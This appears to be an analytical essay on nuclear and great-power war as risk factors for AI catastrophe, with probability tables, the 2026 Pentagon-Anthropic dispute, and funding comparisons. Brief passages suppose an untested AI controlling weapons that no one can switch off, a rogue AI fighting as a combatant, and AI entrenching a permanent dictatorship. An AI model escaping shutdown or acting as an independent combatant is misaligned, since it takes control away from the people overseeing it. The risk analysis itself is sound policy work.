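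The Center on Long-Term Risk also traces the Indian, Pakistani and Israeli nuclear programmes to wars or conflicts with neighbours, and concludes that international conflict has always been behind nuclear development. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the list includes only countries that built the bomb and leaves out the many that fought wars but never tried to build one.

The Soviet biological weapons programme is a more worrying precedent. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons but has no routine inspections. It then greatly expanded a secret programme that, according to GiveWell, employed tens of thousands of researchers. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and the government blamed contaminated meat. A secret AI programme could also hide its accidents, so other developers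 would learn nothing from them.

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had a better outcome. Within a year, the United States and the Soviet Union had set up a direct communications line and, with Britain, signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Yet the Soviet Union also responded to the crisis by building many more missiles, and both countries kept testing underground.

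| Conflict | Secrecy and competition that followed | Cooperation that followed |
|---|---|---|
| First World War | Rearmament and a second world war | League of Nations; 1925 ban on using chemical and biological weapons |
| Second World War | Secret American and Soviet bomb programmes | United Nations; failed talks on international control of nuclear technology |
| Cuban missile crisis | Soviet missile build-up | Communications line and partial test ban, both in 1963 |
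| Cold War rivalry in the 1970s | Secret Soviet biological weapons programme | Biological Weapons Convention; limits on nuclear missiles |

War and near-war have thus produced both secrecy and cooperation, often at the same time. The test ban had two advantages that an AI agreement after a nuclear war might lack. Both governments had survived the crisis intact, and each could detect the other's violations, because an explosion in the atmosphere releases fallout that instruments pick up thousands of kilometres away. The biological weapons ban had no such check, and training an AI system leaves far less evidence than a nuclear test.

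The Cuban missile crisis is therefore a better guide to what might follow a near miss, or the explosion of a single weapon, than to the aftermath of a full-scale war. A small nuclear war might frighten governments into cooperating on other dangers. Beckstead doubts this. He notes that people cite the 1918 influenza pandemic as a warning about later pandemics, but that it did little to prepare anyone for nuclear weapons. Sören Mindermann, in a comment under the GiveWell essay, replied that influenza was not a failure of coordination between states, and that a disaster caused by such a failure might teach a more general lesson. Beckstead answered that many devastating wars have been such failures, and they don't seem to have made states better at dealing with climate change.

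Governments would most easily apply the lesson of the war to AI if AI had helped cause it. If people traced a mistaken launch to a faulty AI warning system, governments would have an obvious reason to restrict AI, much as the Cuban missile crisis gave them a reason to restrict nuclear tests.

### A shift in the balance of power

After Grilo published his very low estimate of the risk of extinction, Shulman discussed with him how a war could decide which country builds advanced AI. In Shulman's scenario, NATO and Russia fight a nuclear war that largely destroys the NATO economies and their supply of computer chips. China survives and dominates what is left of the international system, just as powerful AI is about to arrive. China's leader could then use AI to make a dictatorship permanent, and that one person's values would override everyone else's.

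AI could make a dictatorship last because it could replace the soldiers, police and officials whose cooperation every past dictator has needed. It could also watch the whole population, and it would not grow old. If no foreign rival were strong enough to intervene, the regime might never fall, which would be an existential catastrophe even if nobody died.

A war could also lower the level of AI a state would need to dominate the world. *Superintelligence Strategy* distinguishes "subnuclear dominance", in which a state can subdue its rivals without upsetting nuclear deterrence, from a "strategic monopoly", in which it can also overcome deterrence. Today a strategic monopoly would require AI that could disarm the United States and Russia. If both countries had already fired or lost most of their weapons, much weaker AI might be enough. But they would probably keep some in reserve, and a few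 submarines with unused missiles could still deter a third country.

China would have to stay out of the war, and both sides would have to avoid attacking it. Grilo suggests that the United States might attack China to keep it from taking over as the leading power.

Shulman notes that his scenario doesn't depend on an extreme nuclear winter, and in fact it works only without one. In the 150 Tg simulations, only the south-east of China stays above freezing in summer, and a government facing the resulting famine would struggle to run a large AI programme. China would also need enough chips. It makes many of its own, but the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced ones, and war in Europe could end the supply of machines and spare parts.

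Other wars would favour other countries. A war between the United States and China could leave Europe or India in the strongest position, and an American victory could give an American president the same temptation. After a severe nuclear winter, the countries best able to feed themselves would include Australia, New Zealand, Argentina and Brazil. All four are democracies, but none is close to building advanced AI alone. Shulman's scenario shows how a war could lead to permanent dictatorship, but not that war would usually shift power towards dictatorships.

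### Harder values

A war could also change what people want from AI. Hungry and frightened survivors might support harsher leaders and care less about foreigners or minorities. If they built advanced AI while they still felt this way, they might train it to serve those values, and a system powerful enough to keep control could preserve them after people would otherwise have changed their minds. This risk would be greater if survivors built advanced AI within ten years than if they took three centuries to rebuild, which would give them time to become more generous first.

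Beckstead argues that the social progress of the past few centuries, including democracy and the abolition of slavery, has no parallel in history, and that nobody understands its causes well enough to be sure it would continue after a catastrophe. Colin Rust, another commenter on the GiveWell essay, pointed out that the Black Death is usually thought to have helped social progress in western Europe by weakening serfdom and raising wages. Beckstead replied that the plague came before the period of rapid progress, so it can't show whether a disaster would interrupt that progress now.

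The evidence from the 20th century is also mixed. Dictatorships spread through Europe in the two decades after the First World War, while West Germany and Japan became stable democracies after the Second. Victorious democracies with working economies oversaw both changes, but there might be no such country to help after a full-scale nuclear war.

Two models that Denkenberger published in 2022, cited in the discussion of Ladish's article, assume that a full-scale nuclear war would reduce the value of humanity's long-term future, by 24% in one model and 7% in the other. These losses cover much more than extinction. A commenter on *Nuclear weapons problem profile* explains that estimates of this kind can include the loss from AI with slightly worse values becoming permanent, and that one of them came from a poll of researchers. These estimates are therefore informed opinion and can't serve as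 independent evidence that values would get worse.

### The release of other weapons

An all-out nuclear war would also make governments much more likely to release engineered diseases, as Shulman warned. The Soviet Union developed such diseases as strategic weapons for use in such a war. A pandemic that began during a nuclear war would spread among hungry people after hospitals and vaccine factories had been destroyed, and it could reach countries that no warhead had hit.

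A government that expects to be destroyed has little reason to hold back an untested AI system that might save it. It could give the AI control of drones or cyberweapons during the war, and there might be no one left with the authority or equipment to switch the system off. In the discussion under Ladish's article, Shulman mentioned the possibility of a war in which a rogue AI is one of the combatants.

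Grilo asked whether there was any evidence that a nuclear war would greatly increase the chance of a state releasing its biological weapons. The Soviet programme shows that one government prepared to use them, but not that it would have done so. A contagious disease would also threaten survivors in the country that released it. Its main use would be to deter or avenge an attack, but it can't deter anyone if the programme is secret.

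### Whether a war would delay AI

A large nuclear war could also make AI safer by postponing it. Training advanced systems takes huge numbers of chips, a lot of electricity and a worldwide supply chain, and a war could destroy all of these. A new chip factory takes several years to build even in peacetime. If a war destroyed the main factories in Taiwan and South Korea and the laboratories in California, progress could stop for a decade or more.

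Smaller wars would probably have much less effect. An exchange between India and Pakistan would leave the chip factories standing, and a war that spared several rich countries might even speed up AI development if their governments came to see AI as protection. Much of the existing technology and expertise would also survive. Trained models are files that anyone can copy, engineers in many countries know how to build them, and chips in undamaged data centres would keep working for years.

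Delaying AI development reduces the risk if people use the time well. AI safety researchers would have to survive and be able to continue their work, and governments would have to agree on limits during the pause. But many safety researchers live around San Francisco and London, both likely targets in a full-scale war, so the war could set back safety work as much as AI development.

Beckstead argues that even if the researchers survived, they would have trouble preparing for systems that didn't exist yet. He thinks the quality of the people and institutions in charge matters more than a few extra decades. He was writing in 2015, when there was little to study. Researchers now have powerful systems to experiment on, so an extra ten years would be more useful than it was then, provided they still had the computers. The Center on Long-Term Risk similarly argues that although a poorer world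 might have more time for reflection, prosperity allows more people to think about such questions and makes societies less hostile to each other.

A delay in AI development could also end abruptly. Suppose researchers kept improving their algorithms for 20 years while chips were scarce. When the chip factories reopened, AI might advance as far in months as it otherwise would have in years, leaving people little time to react. During the delay, people would also be exposed to other dangers, including a second war.

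The net effect depends on whether delay lowers the risk more than militarisation raises it. The table shows the risk of an AI catastrophe after a war, using an invented example in which the risk without a war is 10%.

| Reduction in risk from delay | Militarisation raises the risk 1.2 times | 1.5 times | 2 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12% | 15% | 20% |
| 30% | 8.4% | 10.5% | 14% |
| 50% | 6% | 7.5% | 10% |

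In three of the nine cases, the survivors face a smaller risk from AI than they would have without the war, and in one the risk is the same. Nobody knows which case is realistic. One of Ladish's critics thought a nuclear war was unusually likely to change humanity's course, for better or worse, and Ladish agreed that it is very hard to tell which. None of this would justify a nuclear war, because it would kill hundreds of millions of people or more, and governments could agree to delay AI without one.

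A nuclear war seems more likely to make later AI more dangerous overall if it leaves several capable, hostile states with their industry mostly intact, because those states would have a reason to race to build AI and the means to do it. If the war destroys most of the world's industry, the delay to AI development matters more. The wars that pose the greatest direct risk are therefore not necessarily the ones that would most increase the danger from AI.

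### Grilo's objections

Grilo suspects that people turned to the indirect argument because the direct one weakened. In his experience, when people study one aspect of a risk and find it smaller than they feared, they move on to an aspect they understand less well. In this case, he thinks they moved from extinction to the effect of a war on the values of future AI. He expects further study to lower estimates of the indirect risk too.

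This is a reasonable warning about poorly understood risks, but the history doesn't fit it well. Beckstead and the Center on Long-Term Risk both made the indirect argument years before Grilo published his estimate, and they already thought nuclear war was unlikely to kill everyone. Evidence that some people would survive also does little to weaken the indirect argument, since only survivors could build dangerous AI.

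He also objects that other catastrophes have knock-on effects. A severe pandemic or a financial collapse could also make states hostile and governments authoritarian. That matters when comparing nuclear war with other dangers, but it doesn't make the effects of nuclear war any smaller. Those effects may also be unusually large, because a full-scale war would mainly hit the countries that lead in AI and would leave behind enemies with a reason to arm.

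They disagree most sharply about permanent dictatorship. Grilo wrote that he would not be surprised if the chance of a nuclear war leading to one through AI was below 1 in 100 million this century. If there is a 25% chance of a full-scale war by 2100, as in the earlier worked example, his figure would mean that fewer than one in 25 million such wars would lead to a permanent dictatorship through AI. It is hard to see what evidence could justify so much confidence about a chain of political events. Shulman considers an AI-enabled dictatorship led by the Chinese Communist Party a real possibility, but he gives no probability.

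Grilo is more convincing when he says that most of the risk of permanent dictatorship probably doesn't involve a nuclear war. A government could use AI to entrench itself in peacetime. He also says there is little research on how much it would matter whether a democracy or a dictatorship built powerful AI first, and Shulman agrees that academic journals have published little about it. Grilo accepts that the long-term effects of nuclear war could be crucial to judging its importance and deserve more study.

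### Rivalry without a war

If rivalry alone is enough to militarise AI, a nuclear war would make less difference. Founders Pledge's *Great power competition and transformative technologies report* argues that competition between the most powerful states is probably one of the biggest drivers of existential risk, and much of that competition takes place in peacetime. Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race alone to speed up the automation of warfare.

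American policy in 2026 supports them. On 9 January the Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, adopted a strategy to become an "AI-first" fighting force. In the strategy, Secretary Pete Hegseth told commanders that moving too slowly was a greater danger than "imperfect alignment", without defining alignment. He also told them to weigh risks "as if we were at war", and set up a board that can waive any requirement not written into law. The department wants to use the newest models within 30 days of their public release, which leaves little time to test them for military work.

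Hegseth has also described testing requirements as an obstacle, at a time when the United States was not at war with China or Russia. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes him as saying that barriers in areas such as testing, evaluation and data sharing "are now treated as operational risks".

The strategy requires AI contracts to allow "any lawful use", which led to a dispute with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic wanted to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The department refused and designated the company a supply chain risk. By September, the department had moved about 90% of its classified AI work to other suppliers, as Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*.

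The courts have since disagreed about the designation, which the department made under two different laws. On 27 August a federal judge ruled that the Pentagon could stop buying Claude but could not punish the company for refusing its terms, according to Popular AI's *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (2026). Four weeks later an appeals court ruled for the government, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

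This is good evidence that rivalry can push a government to value speed over caution and to penalise a developer that sets limits. But AI isn't yet fully militarised, because private companies still develop the leading American models, mainly for civilian customers, and the armed forces buy them afterwards. Some officials complain that they are behind. One told Vincent that work which takes four hours on government systems takes 20 minutes at home with Claude.

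*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) sets out the hypothesis that conflicts outside the great powers increase the expected harm from losing control of AI. Such conflicts could leave less time for decisions, make the great powers feel more threatened and weaken the norms that restrain them.

A nuclear war could remove the remaining restraints on government use of AI. In 2026 a company could refuse the Pentagon's terms, sue the government and keep selling its models to everyone else. A government that had just lost several cities could take over the company's data centres under emergency powers, and few judges or voters would be likely to object.

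## What this means for the priority of preventing great-power war

Preventing a nuclear war would save an enormous number of lives, regardless of its effect on AI. Whether it is also one of the best ways to protect humanity's long-term future depends on how much of the total risk comes from war and how much anyone can reduce that part.

### What a risk factor contributes

War adds this much to the overall chance of an existential catastrophe:

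P(war) × [P(catastrophe, given war) − P(catastrophe, given no war)]

The overall chance is an average of the chances with and without a war, weighted by how likely each case is. Subtracting the chance without a war leaves the probability of war multiplied by how much higher the chance is with a war than without one.

Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 20% chance of a full-scale nuclear war this century, a 0.05% chance that such a war would directly cause extinction, and a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe if there is no war.

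| Effect of the war | Calculation | Change in overall risk (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct extinction | 20% × 0.05 | +0.01 |
| AI risk rises from 10% to 12% | 20% × 2 | +0.4 |
| AI risk falls from 10% to 9% | 20% × −1 | −0.2 |

War affects existential risk mainly through its effect on AI. If war raised AI risk from 10% to 10.05%, that increase would matter as much as the entire direct risk of extinction from war, and nobody can estimate AI risk that precisely. If war instead lowered AI risk to 9%, perhaps by delaying AI, preventing war would slightly increase existential risk. The long-term case for preventing war therefore depends on a difficult judgement about AI, unlike the case based on saving lives.

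The chance and the damage in the formula have to refer to the same kind of war. Many great-power wars would stop well short of a full nuclear exchange, so multiplying the chance of any great-power war by the damage from the worst one would overstate the risk.

The formula also leaves out rivalry that never becomes war. Suppose better relations between the United States and China cut AI risk from 10% to 9.5% in the 80% of cases without a war. That would remove 0.4 percentage points of overall risk, as much as preventing the war removes in the second row of the table. How states avoid war therefore matters, because negotiating may also reduce AI risk, while relying on building more weapons may leave them still racing to build AI.

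In *The Precipice*, Ord treats great-power war as a risk factor. He guessed that about a tenth of all existential risk over the next century would disappear without the danger of such a war. He put the total risk at 1 in 6, so a tenth is about 1.7 percentage points, or 17 times his estimate of the existential risk from nuclear war. Most of those 1.7 points must therefore come from the effect of war and rivalry on other dangers, such as AI and engineered diseases.

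### How often great powers fight

Clare estimated a 45% chance of a war between great powers from 2023 to 2100. He counts the United States, China, Russia and India as great powers and includes wars far smaller than the world wars.

He started from the past five centuries, in which great powers fought each other about twice a century, or a 2% chance each year. At that rate, the chance of getting from 1945 to 2022 without such a war was only 21%, so he also considered the possibility that the risk fell by 80% after the Second World War, to 0.4% a year. The table reconstructs his calculation.

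| | Risk has not changed | Risk has fallen |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of war per year | 2% | 0.4% |
| Clare's confidence before counting the years of peace | 65% | 35% |
| Chance of 77 years without a war | 21% | 73% |
| Clare's confidence afterwards | 35% | 65% |
| Chance of war in the next 77 years | 79% | 27% |

Weighting the two figures in the last row by his final confidence in each hypothesis gives 45%. This result depends moderately on his initial confidence that the risk had not changed. Starting at 40% would give a result of 35%, and starting at 80% would give 55%.

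The Korean War could make a bigger difference. Chinese and American troops fought each other there until 1953, and Clare himself calls it the last war in which soldiers from competing great powers fought. If we count it as the one great-power war since 1945, the same calculation gives about 65%. If we assume the risk fell only after 1953 and start counting peaceful years then, it gives about 46%.

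There are good reasons to think the risk of great-power war has fallen. Nuclear weapons make such a war far more destructive, and trade gives the great powers more to lose. Clare cites research implying that the growth of trade between the United States and China had cut their chance of conflict by 27% by the early 2000s. But world trade was also at a record high just before the First World War. Democracies almost never fight each other, but this offers little reassurance because neither China nor Russia is a democracy.

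The political scientist Bear Braumoeller found no clear long-term trend in how often states have fought since the early 19th century. A critic pointed out that his data for 1816 cover only 23 states, all European except the United States and Turkey. Another dataset includes 135. Europe was unusually peaceful just after the Napoleonic Wars, so comparing Europe in those years with the whole modern world could hide a real decline in war.

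Forecasters disagree too. Five members of the forecasting group Samotsvety put the chance of a great-power war this century at 23.5%, about half of Clare's 45%. In 80,000 Hours' *Great power conflict*, Clare gives about a one-in-three chance by 2050. At a steady rate, his 45% would imply only about 19% by then, but he also takes account of current tensions and the competition over AI.

The size of the war matters at least as much. Founders Pledge's *Great power conflict report*, which summarises earlier work by Clare, gives a one-in-three chance of a war on the scale of the Second World War or larger over the next 100 years. Clare later put the chance of a war at least that bad by 2100 at around 10%. The different periods explain little of this gap, so his estimates for very large wars are uncertain by at least a factor of three.

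### From war to catastrophe

Clare estimated how bad a war could get using a curve that Braumoeller had fitted to deaths in past wars. According to this curve, each war has about a 1 in 200 chance of killing twice as many soldiers as the Second World War, and a 3 in 10,000 chance of killing eight billion people. States have started a new war about once every two years, which would mean 38 more by 2100. There would be an 18% chance that at least one of those wars was twice as deadly as the Second World War, and a 1.2% chance that one killed everyone. Clare lowered the first figure to 8% because war may have become less likely. His estimate for extinction stayed at about 1% because he also doubled Braumoeller's figure to allow for civilian deaths.

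Clare and Rani Martin examined this method in *How bad could a war get*. They found seven works that fitted such a curve to war deaths. Only two had tested other curves, and both found that some of those fitted well too. The choice of curve greatly affects the result, as it does for Grilo's estimate. An extinction-level war would also have to continue after most of the people fighting it were dead. Clare found it hard to imagine how the Second World War could have escalated until it killed every farmer in Australia.

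The Samotsvety forecasters put the chance of an extinction-level war this century at 0.1%, a tenth of Clare's figure. Grilo also challenged Clare's figure in *Can a war cause human extinction*. He measured deaths per year as a share of the world's population instead of deaths per war. A critic objected that researchers in international relations very rarely measure war deaths this way.

Clare has since decided that his 1% was too high as a central estimate. In the 80,000 Hours profile, he gives a range of 0.025% to 1% for an extinction-level war. To get the low end, he assumed that conventional, nuclear and biological weapons, AI and future weapons each contribute about 0.005%. He then doubled the range to allow for wars that leave survivors but permanently damage the future. The result, 0.05% to 2%, excludes the chance that conflict destroys cooperation and so leads to a later AI catastrophe.

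His earlier model of tension, war and its aftermath is more useful for seeing where the risk might come from, because it gives rough probabilities for each step.

| Pathway | Clare's guesses |
|---|---|
| War leads to the use of new weapons | 30 to 70% chance of use, if they exist; 0.5 to 25% chance that their use causes an existential catastrophe |
| New weapons are used without a war | 5 to 30% chance of use; 0.1 to 15% chance of catastrophe |
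| Large nuclear exchange | About 5% chance of a severe nuclear winter |
| Victor imposes permanent totalitarian rule | 1 in 10,000, given a war |
| Another disaster finishes off the survivors | About 1 in 10,000, given a war |

Clare put the total risk at 1 to 2% by 2100, nearly all of it from new weapons. He thought it more likely than not that someone would invent such weapons. If the probability of that is 50%, his ranges imply a 0.08% to 9% chance that a war would cause a catastrophe through them, so they support his ranking of the pathways better than his total. He was also too uncertain about the risk from tension without war to give a figure for it. Several academics he consulted disliked the model, partly because it leaves out feedback loops, such as when new weapons make states more hostile, which leads them to develop more weapons.

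Founders Pledge reached a similar conclusion in its report on competition over transformative technologies. The report examines seven effects of this competition, which fall into three groups: a higher risk of war, more accidents, and the spread of dangerous technology. Most seem likely to increase the risk of a catastrophe, but some could either raise or lower it. For instance, rivals who fear each other might also develop better defences.

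### How soon advanced AI arrives

A nuclear war can affect the development of advanced AI only if the war comes first. The table shows how likely that is if the chance of nuclear war is 0.5% a year. The last column assumes, as in the first example, that a war would raise AI risk by 2 percentage points.

| Years until advanced AI | Chance of nuclear war first | Addition to AI risk (percentage points) |
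|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 0.02 |
| 10 | 5% | 0.10 |
| 13 | 6% | 0.13 |
| 50 | 22% | 0.44 |

The shorter times now look much more plausible than they did a few years ago. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. It also gives a 35 to 65% chance that AI will surpass top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, which would count as advanced AI.

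Researchers at the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit, published these forecasts on 10 November. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI has sped up progress at Anthropic to about 1.7 times its earlier rate. Less than three months before, under even their most aggressive model, the chance of such a speed-up by November was less than 4%. Forecasts that change this quickly could change again, so it would be unwise to plan for only one date.

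If advanced AI is two years away, preventing nuclear war does only about a twentieth as much to reduce AI risk as it would if advanced AI were 50 years away. A commenter on *Near term focus robustness and flow through effects* argued that if the reason to prevent nuclear war is to gain time to make AI safe, then preventing war competes with working on AI safety directly, and the better choice depends heavily on when AI arrives.

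Slowing AI down would make war prevention more important again. The AI Futures Project wants to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Waiting 13 years instead of two would raise the chance of a nuclear war before superintelligence from 1% to about 6%. Under the table's assumptions, that would add about 0.1 percentage points to AI risk. A delay that made AI even slightly safer would outweigh this increase, but a war could end the agreement that made the delay possible.

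The weakest assumption here is that the risk of war stays the same every year. A rapid rise in AI capability could make war more likely, because a state that is falling behind may think this is its last chance to act. If the risk rose to 5% a year for three years, the chance of war would be 14%, the same as over 30 years at the usual rate. A war in those years might also do more damage than one a decade earlier, since governments would be deciding how to control advanced AI while fighting.

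Short AI timelines make it less valuable to prevent a war decades from now, but possibly more valuable to prevent one in the next few years. They favour work that could help soon, such as keeping crisis communications open, over training specialists who will reach senior positions in 15 years.

Slower work to prevent great-power war might still matter after advanced AI arrives. Many states, religions and political movements survived the Industrial Revolution, and early campaigns for democracy and against slavery affected the industrial societies that followed. A lasting settlement between the great powers could survive the change to an economy run largely by AI, unless that change removed the people and institutions that upheld it.

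### Where more money or effort could help

Preventing war is much less neglected than most existential risks. Clare estimates that about 13,000 people in the United States work on the issues most relevant to great-power war. He assumed that 5% of some 250,000 government employees in related jobs and 5% of 10,000 researchers do so. By comparison, 80,000 Hours had estimated that about 400 people worked on existential risks from AI. That estimate is several years old, and the 5% is a guess. Some of the officials presumably spend more time preparing to win a war than trying to prevent one.

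Some kinds of prevention get very little money from donors. Unofficial diplomacy brings together former officials, scientists and other experts from rival countries, who can speak more freely than their governments and pass ideas back to them. According to Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Risks Program*, such programmes involving the United States receive only $1 million to $4 million a year in donations. Founders Pledge is one of the largest donors, so it has an interest in presenting the field as promising. It also funds confidence-building measures for military AI, steps that reassure rivals or help them avoid misunderstandings.

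Founders Pledge's *2025 Impact Report* shows how small the individual grants are. The organisation's fund gave $250,000 for American, Chinese and Russian experts to discuss nuclear weapons, and $200,000 for talks on AI and biosecurity that include American and Chinese experts. The largest grant, $400,000, went to research on how to stop a nuclear war after it has started. Another $100,000 paid for adding advanced AI to a training programme for arms-control negotiators.

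Low spending doesn't prove that more money would achieve much, because good projects, or governments willing to listen, may be scarcer than donations. The fund received $8.25 million in 2025 but granted only $1.68 million, though much of the money arrived late in the year and Founders Pledge planned to spend most of it within the next few quarters.

Work on nuclear risk has a similar problem. The Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers, a group of donors, received nearly 500 applications in its first open call and chose 12, which shared $5.44 million. With only about 2% of applications funded, some good projects probably went without money, though many of the rejected ones may have been weak. Founders Pledge had earlier advised that nuclear issues were better funded than emerging technologies.

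Recent figures for AI safety are hard to compare with these. EA Crux Project's wiki page *AI Futures Project* reports that one donor, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, gave $34.33 million in 2025, 86% of it (about $30 million) to AI safety. That does not include spending by AI companies and governments.

| Option | Money given or needed | What it could improve | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
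| Unofficial diplomacy | $1–4 million a year for programmes involving the US | Communication in a crisis; trust over AI | Leaders may ignore it |
| Confidence-building on military AI | No separate total; some small grants | Risk of accidental war; distrust over AI | Promises about software are hard to check |
| Arms control and other nuclear work | $5.44 million in one joint call | Size of arsenals; risk of escalation | Governments have to agree |
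| Famine preparedness | $30–300 million needed for research and trial plants | Number of survivors | Food production needs working industry |
| Direct AI safety work | About $30 million from one donor in 2025 | AI risk with or without a war | AI may advance faster than the research |

Arms control is particularly useful for reducing the risk of direct extinction. In the earlier example of a renewed arms race, nearly 90% of the extinction risk came from the 10% chance that arsenals grew enormously. Keeping arsenals near their present size could therefore prevent most of that risk, even if it did little to make war less likely.

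Confidence-building measures on military AI could reduce the danger of accidental war and the distrust that drives an AI race. States can take some of these measures, such as fail-safe reviews, without an agreement with each other.

Clare guesses that reducing the chance of great-power conflict is at least ten times harder than reducing a specific risk, such as a biological catastrophe, by the same amount. Less conflict would reduce about five kinds of risk at once, which makes up for half of that disadvantage. So he advises most people to work on a specific risk, unless they would be two or three times as effective at preventing war. This reasoning depends on the five risks being roughly equal. If the risk from AI is much larger than the other four, reducing all five has less of an advantage over working on AI alone.

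It is also hard to know which policies prevent war. Specialists disagree about when deterrence works and whether economic ties keep the peace. A larger nuclear arsenal might prevent an all-out war but make smaller conflicts seem safer to start. A new policy adviser could therefore make things worse. Founders Pledge says its biggest concern is tractability, or how much progress is possible, because states have strong incentives to compete and some people within them benefit from it.

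### Working on the indirect effects directly

Grilo doubts that preventing nuclear war is the best way to deal with its indirect effects. In *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated*, he argues that it would be a suspicious coincidence if the work that best reduces the immediate harm of nuclear war were also the best way to address its long-term effects. In his view, someone who fears that a war would lead to careless AI development or permanent dictatorship should usually work on those problems directly.

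The first example supports him. Removing all danger of nuclear war would cut existential risk by 0.41 percentage points, as much as directly reducing AI risk from 10% to 9.59%. A more realistic project might make war a tenth less likely, which direct AI work could match by cutting AI risk from 10% to about 9.96%.

But this result depends on how much a war would increase AI risk. If a war doubled the risk from 10% to 20%, preventing the war would remove 2 percentage points of risk, a fifth as much as eliminating AI risk in a world without war. Some of the war's effects on AI risk would also be hard to address without preventing the war itself. For example, even well-designed rules for AI that governments adopt in peacetime may not survive a nuclear war.

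Grilo's argument is most useful for choosing between kinds of diplomacy. Talks between American and Chinese AI experts are a more direct way to prevent an AI race than talks on missile numbers. Founders Pledge's fund gave $930,000 to unofficial dialogues in 2025, and about $640,000 of that went to dialogues focused on AI. Not all of these involve rivals. One brings together experts from the United States, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, which together control much of the production of advanced chips.

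### How the ranking depends on ethics

People who agree on all the probabilities can still disagree about priorities if they value future generations differently. Suppose the nuclear war in the first example would kill two billion people on average, and an AI catastrophe would kill all 8.2 billion now alive. The war's figures include the 2 percentage points it adds to AI risk.

| Danger | Expected deaths among people now alive | Contribution to existential risk (percentage points) |
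|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 433 million | 0.41 |
| AI without a war | 820 million | 10 |

Someone who counts only people now alive would consider AI about twice as important as nuclear war. Someone who thinks the loss of all future generations outweighs everything else would consider AI about 24 times as important. War prevention would then have to be far more tractable or neglected than AI safety to deserve the next donation, and Clare thinks it is both less tractable and less neglected.

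The ranking also depends on the size of the AI risk. If AI has only a 1% chance of killing everyone, the expected deaths from AI fall to 82 million, and nuclear war is about five times as important for people now alive. An AI catastrophe might also leave many people alive but permanently disempowered. Fewer people would die, but the loss would be almost as great for someone who cares mainly about humanity's future.

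Famine preparedness shows the difference most clearly. It would hardly affect the risk of extinction, because some people would probably survive anyway, though it could help the survivors keep their institutions and rebuild. But it could save the lives of people alive today at a low cost. If $300 million of research enabled 100 million more people to survive a severe nuclear winter, and the chance of such a winter in the next ten years is 0.75%, as the earlier estimates imply, the research would save an expected 750,000 lives at $400 each. Even if it helped only a tenth as many people, the cost would be $4,000 per life, roughly what the best global-health charities spend to save one.
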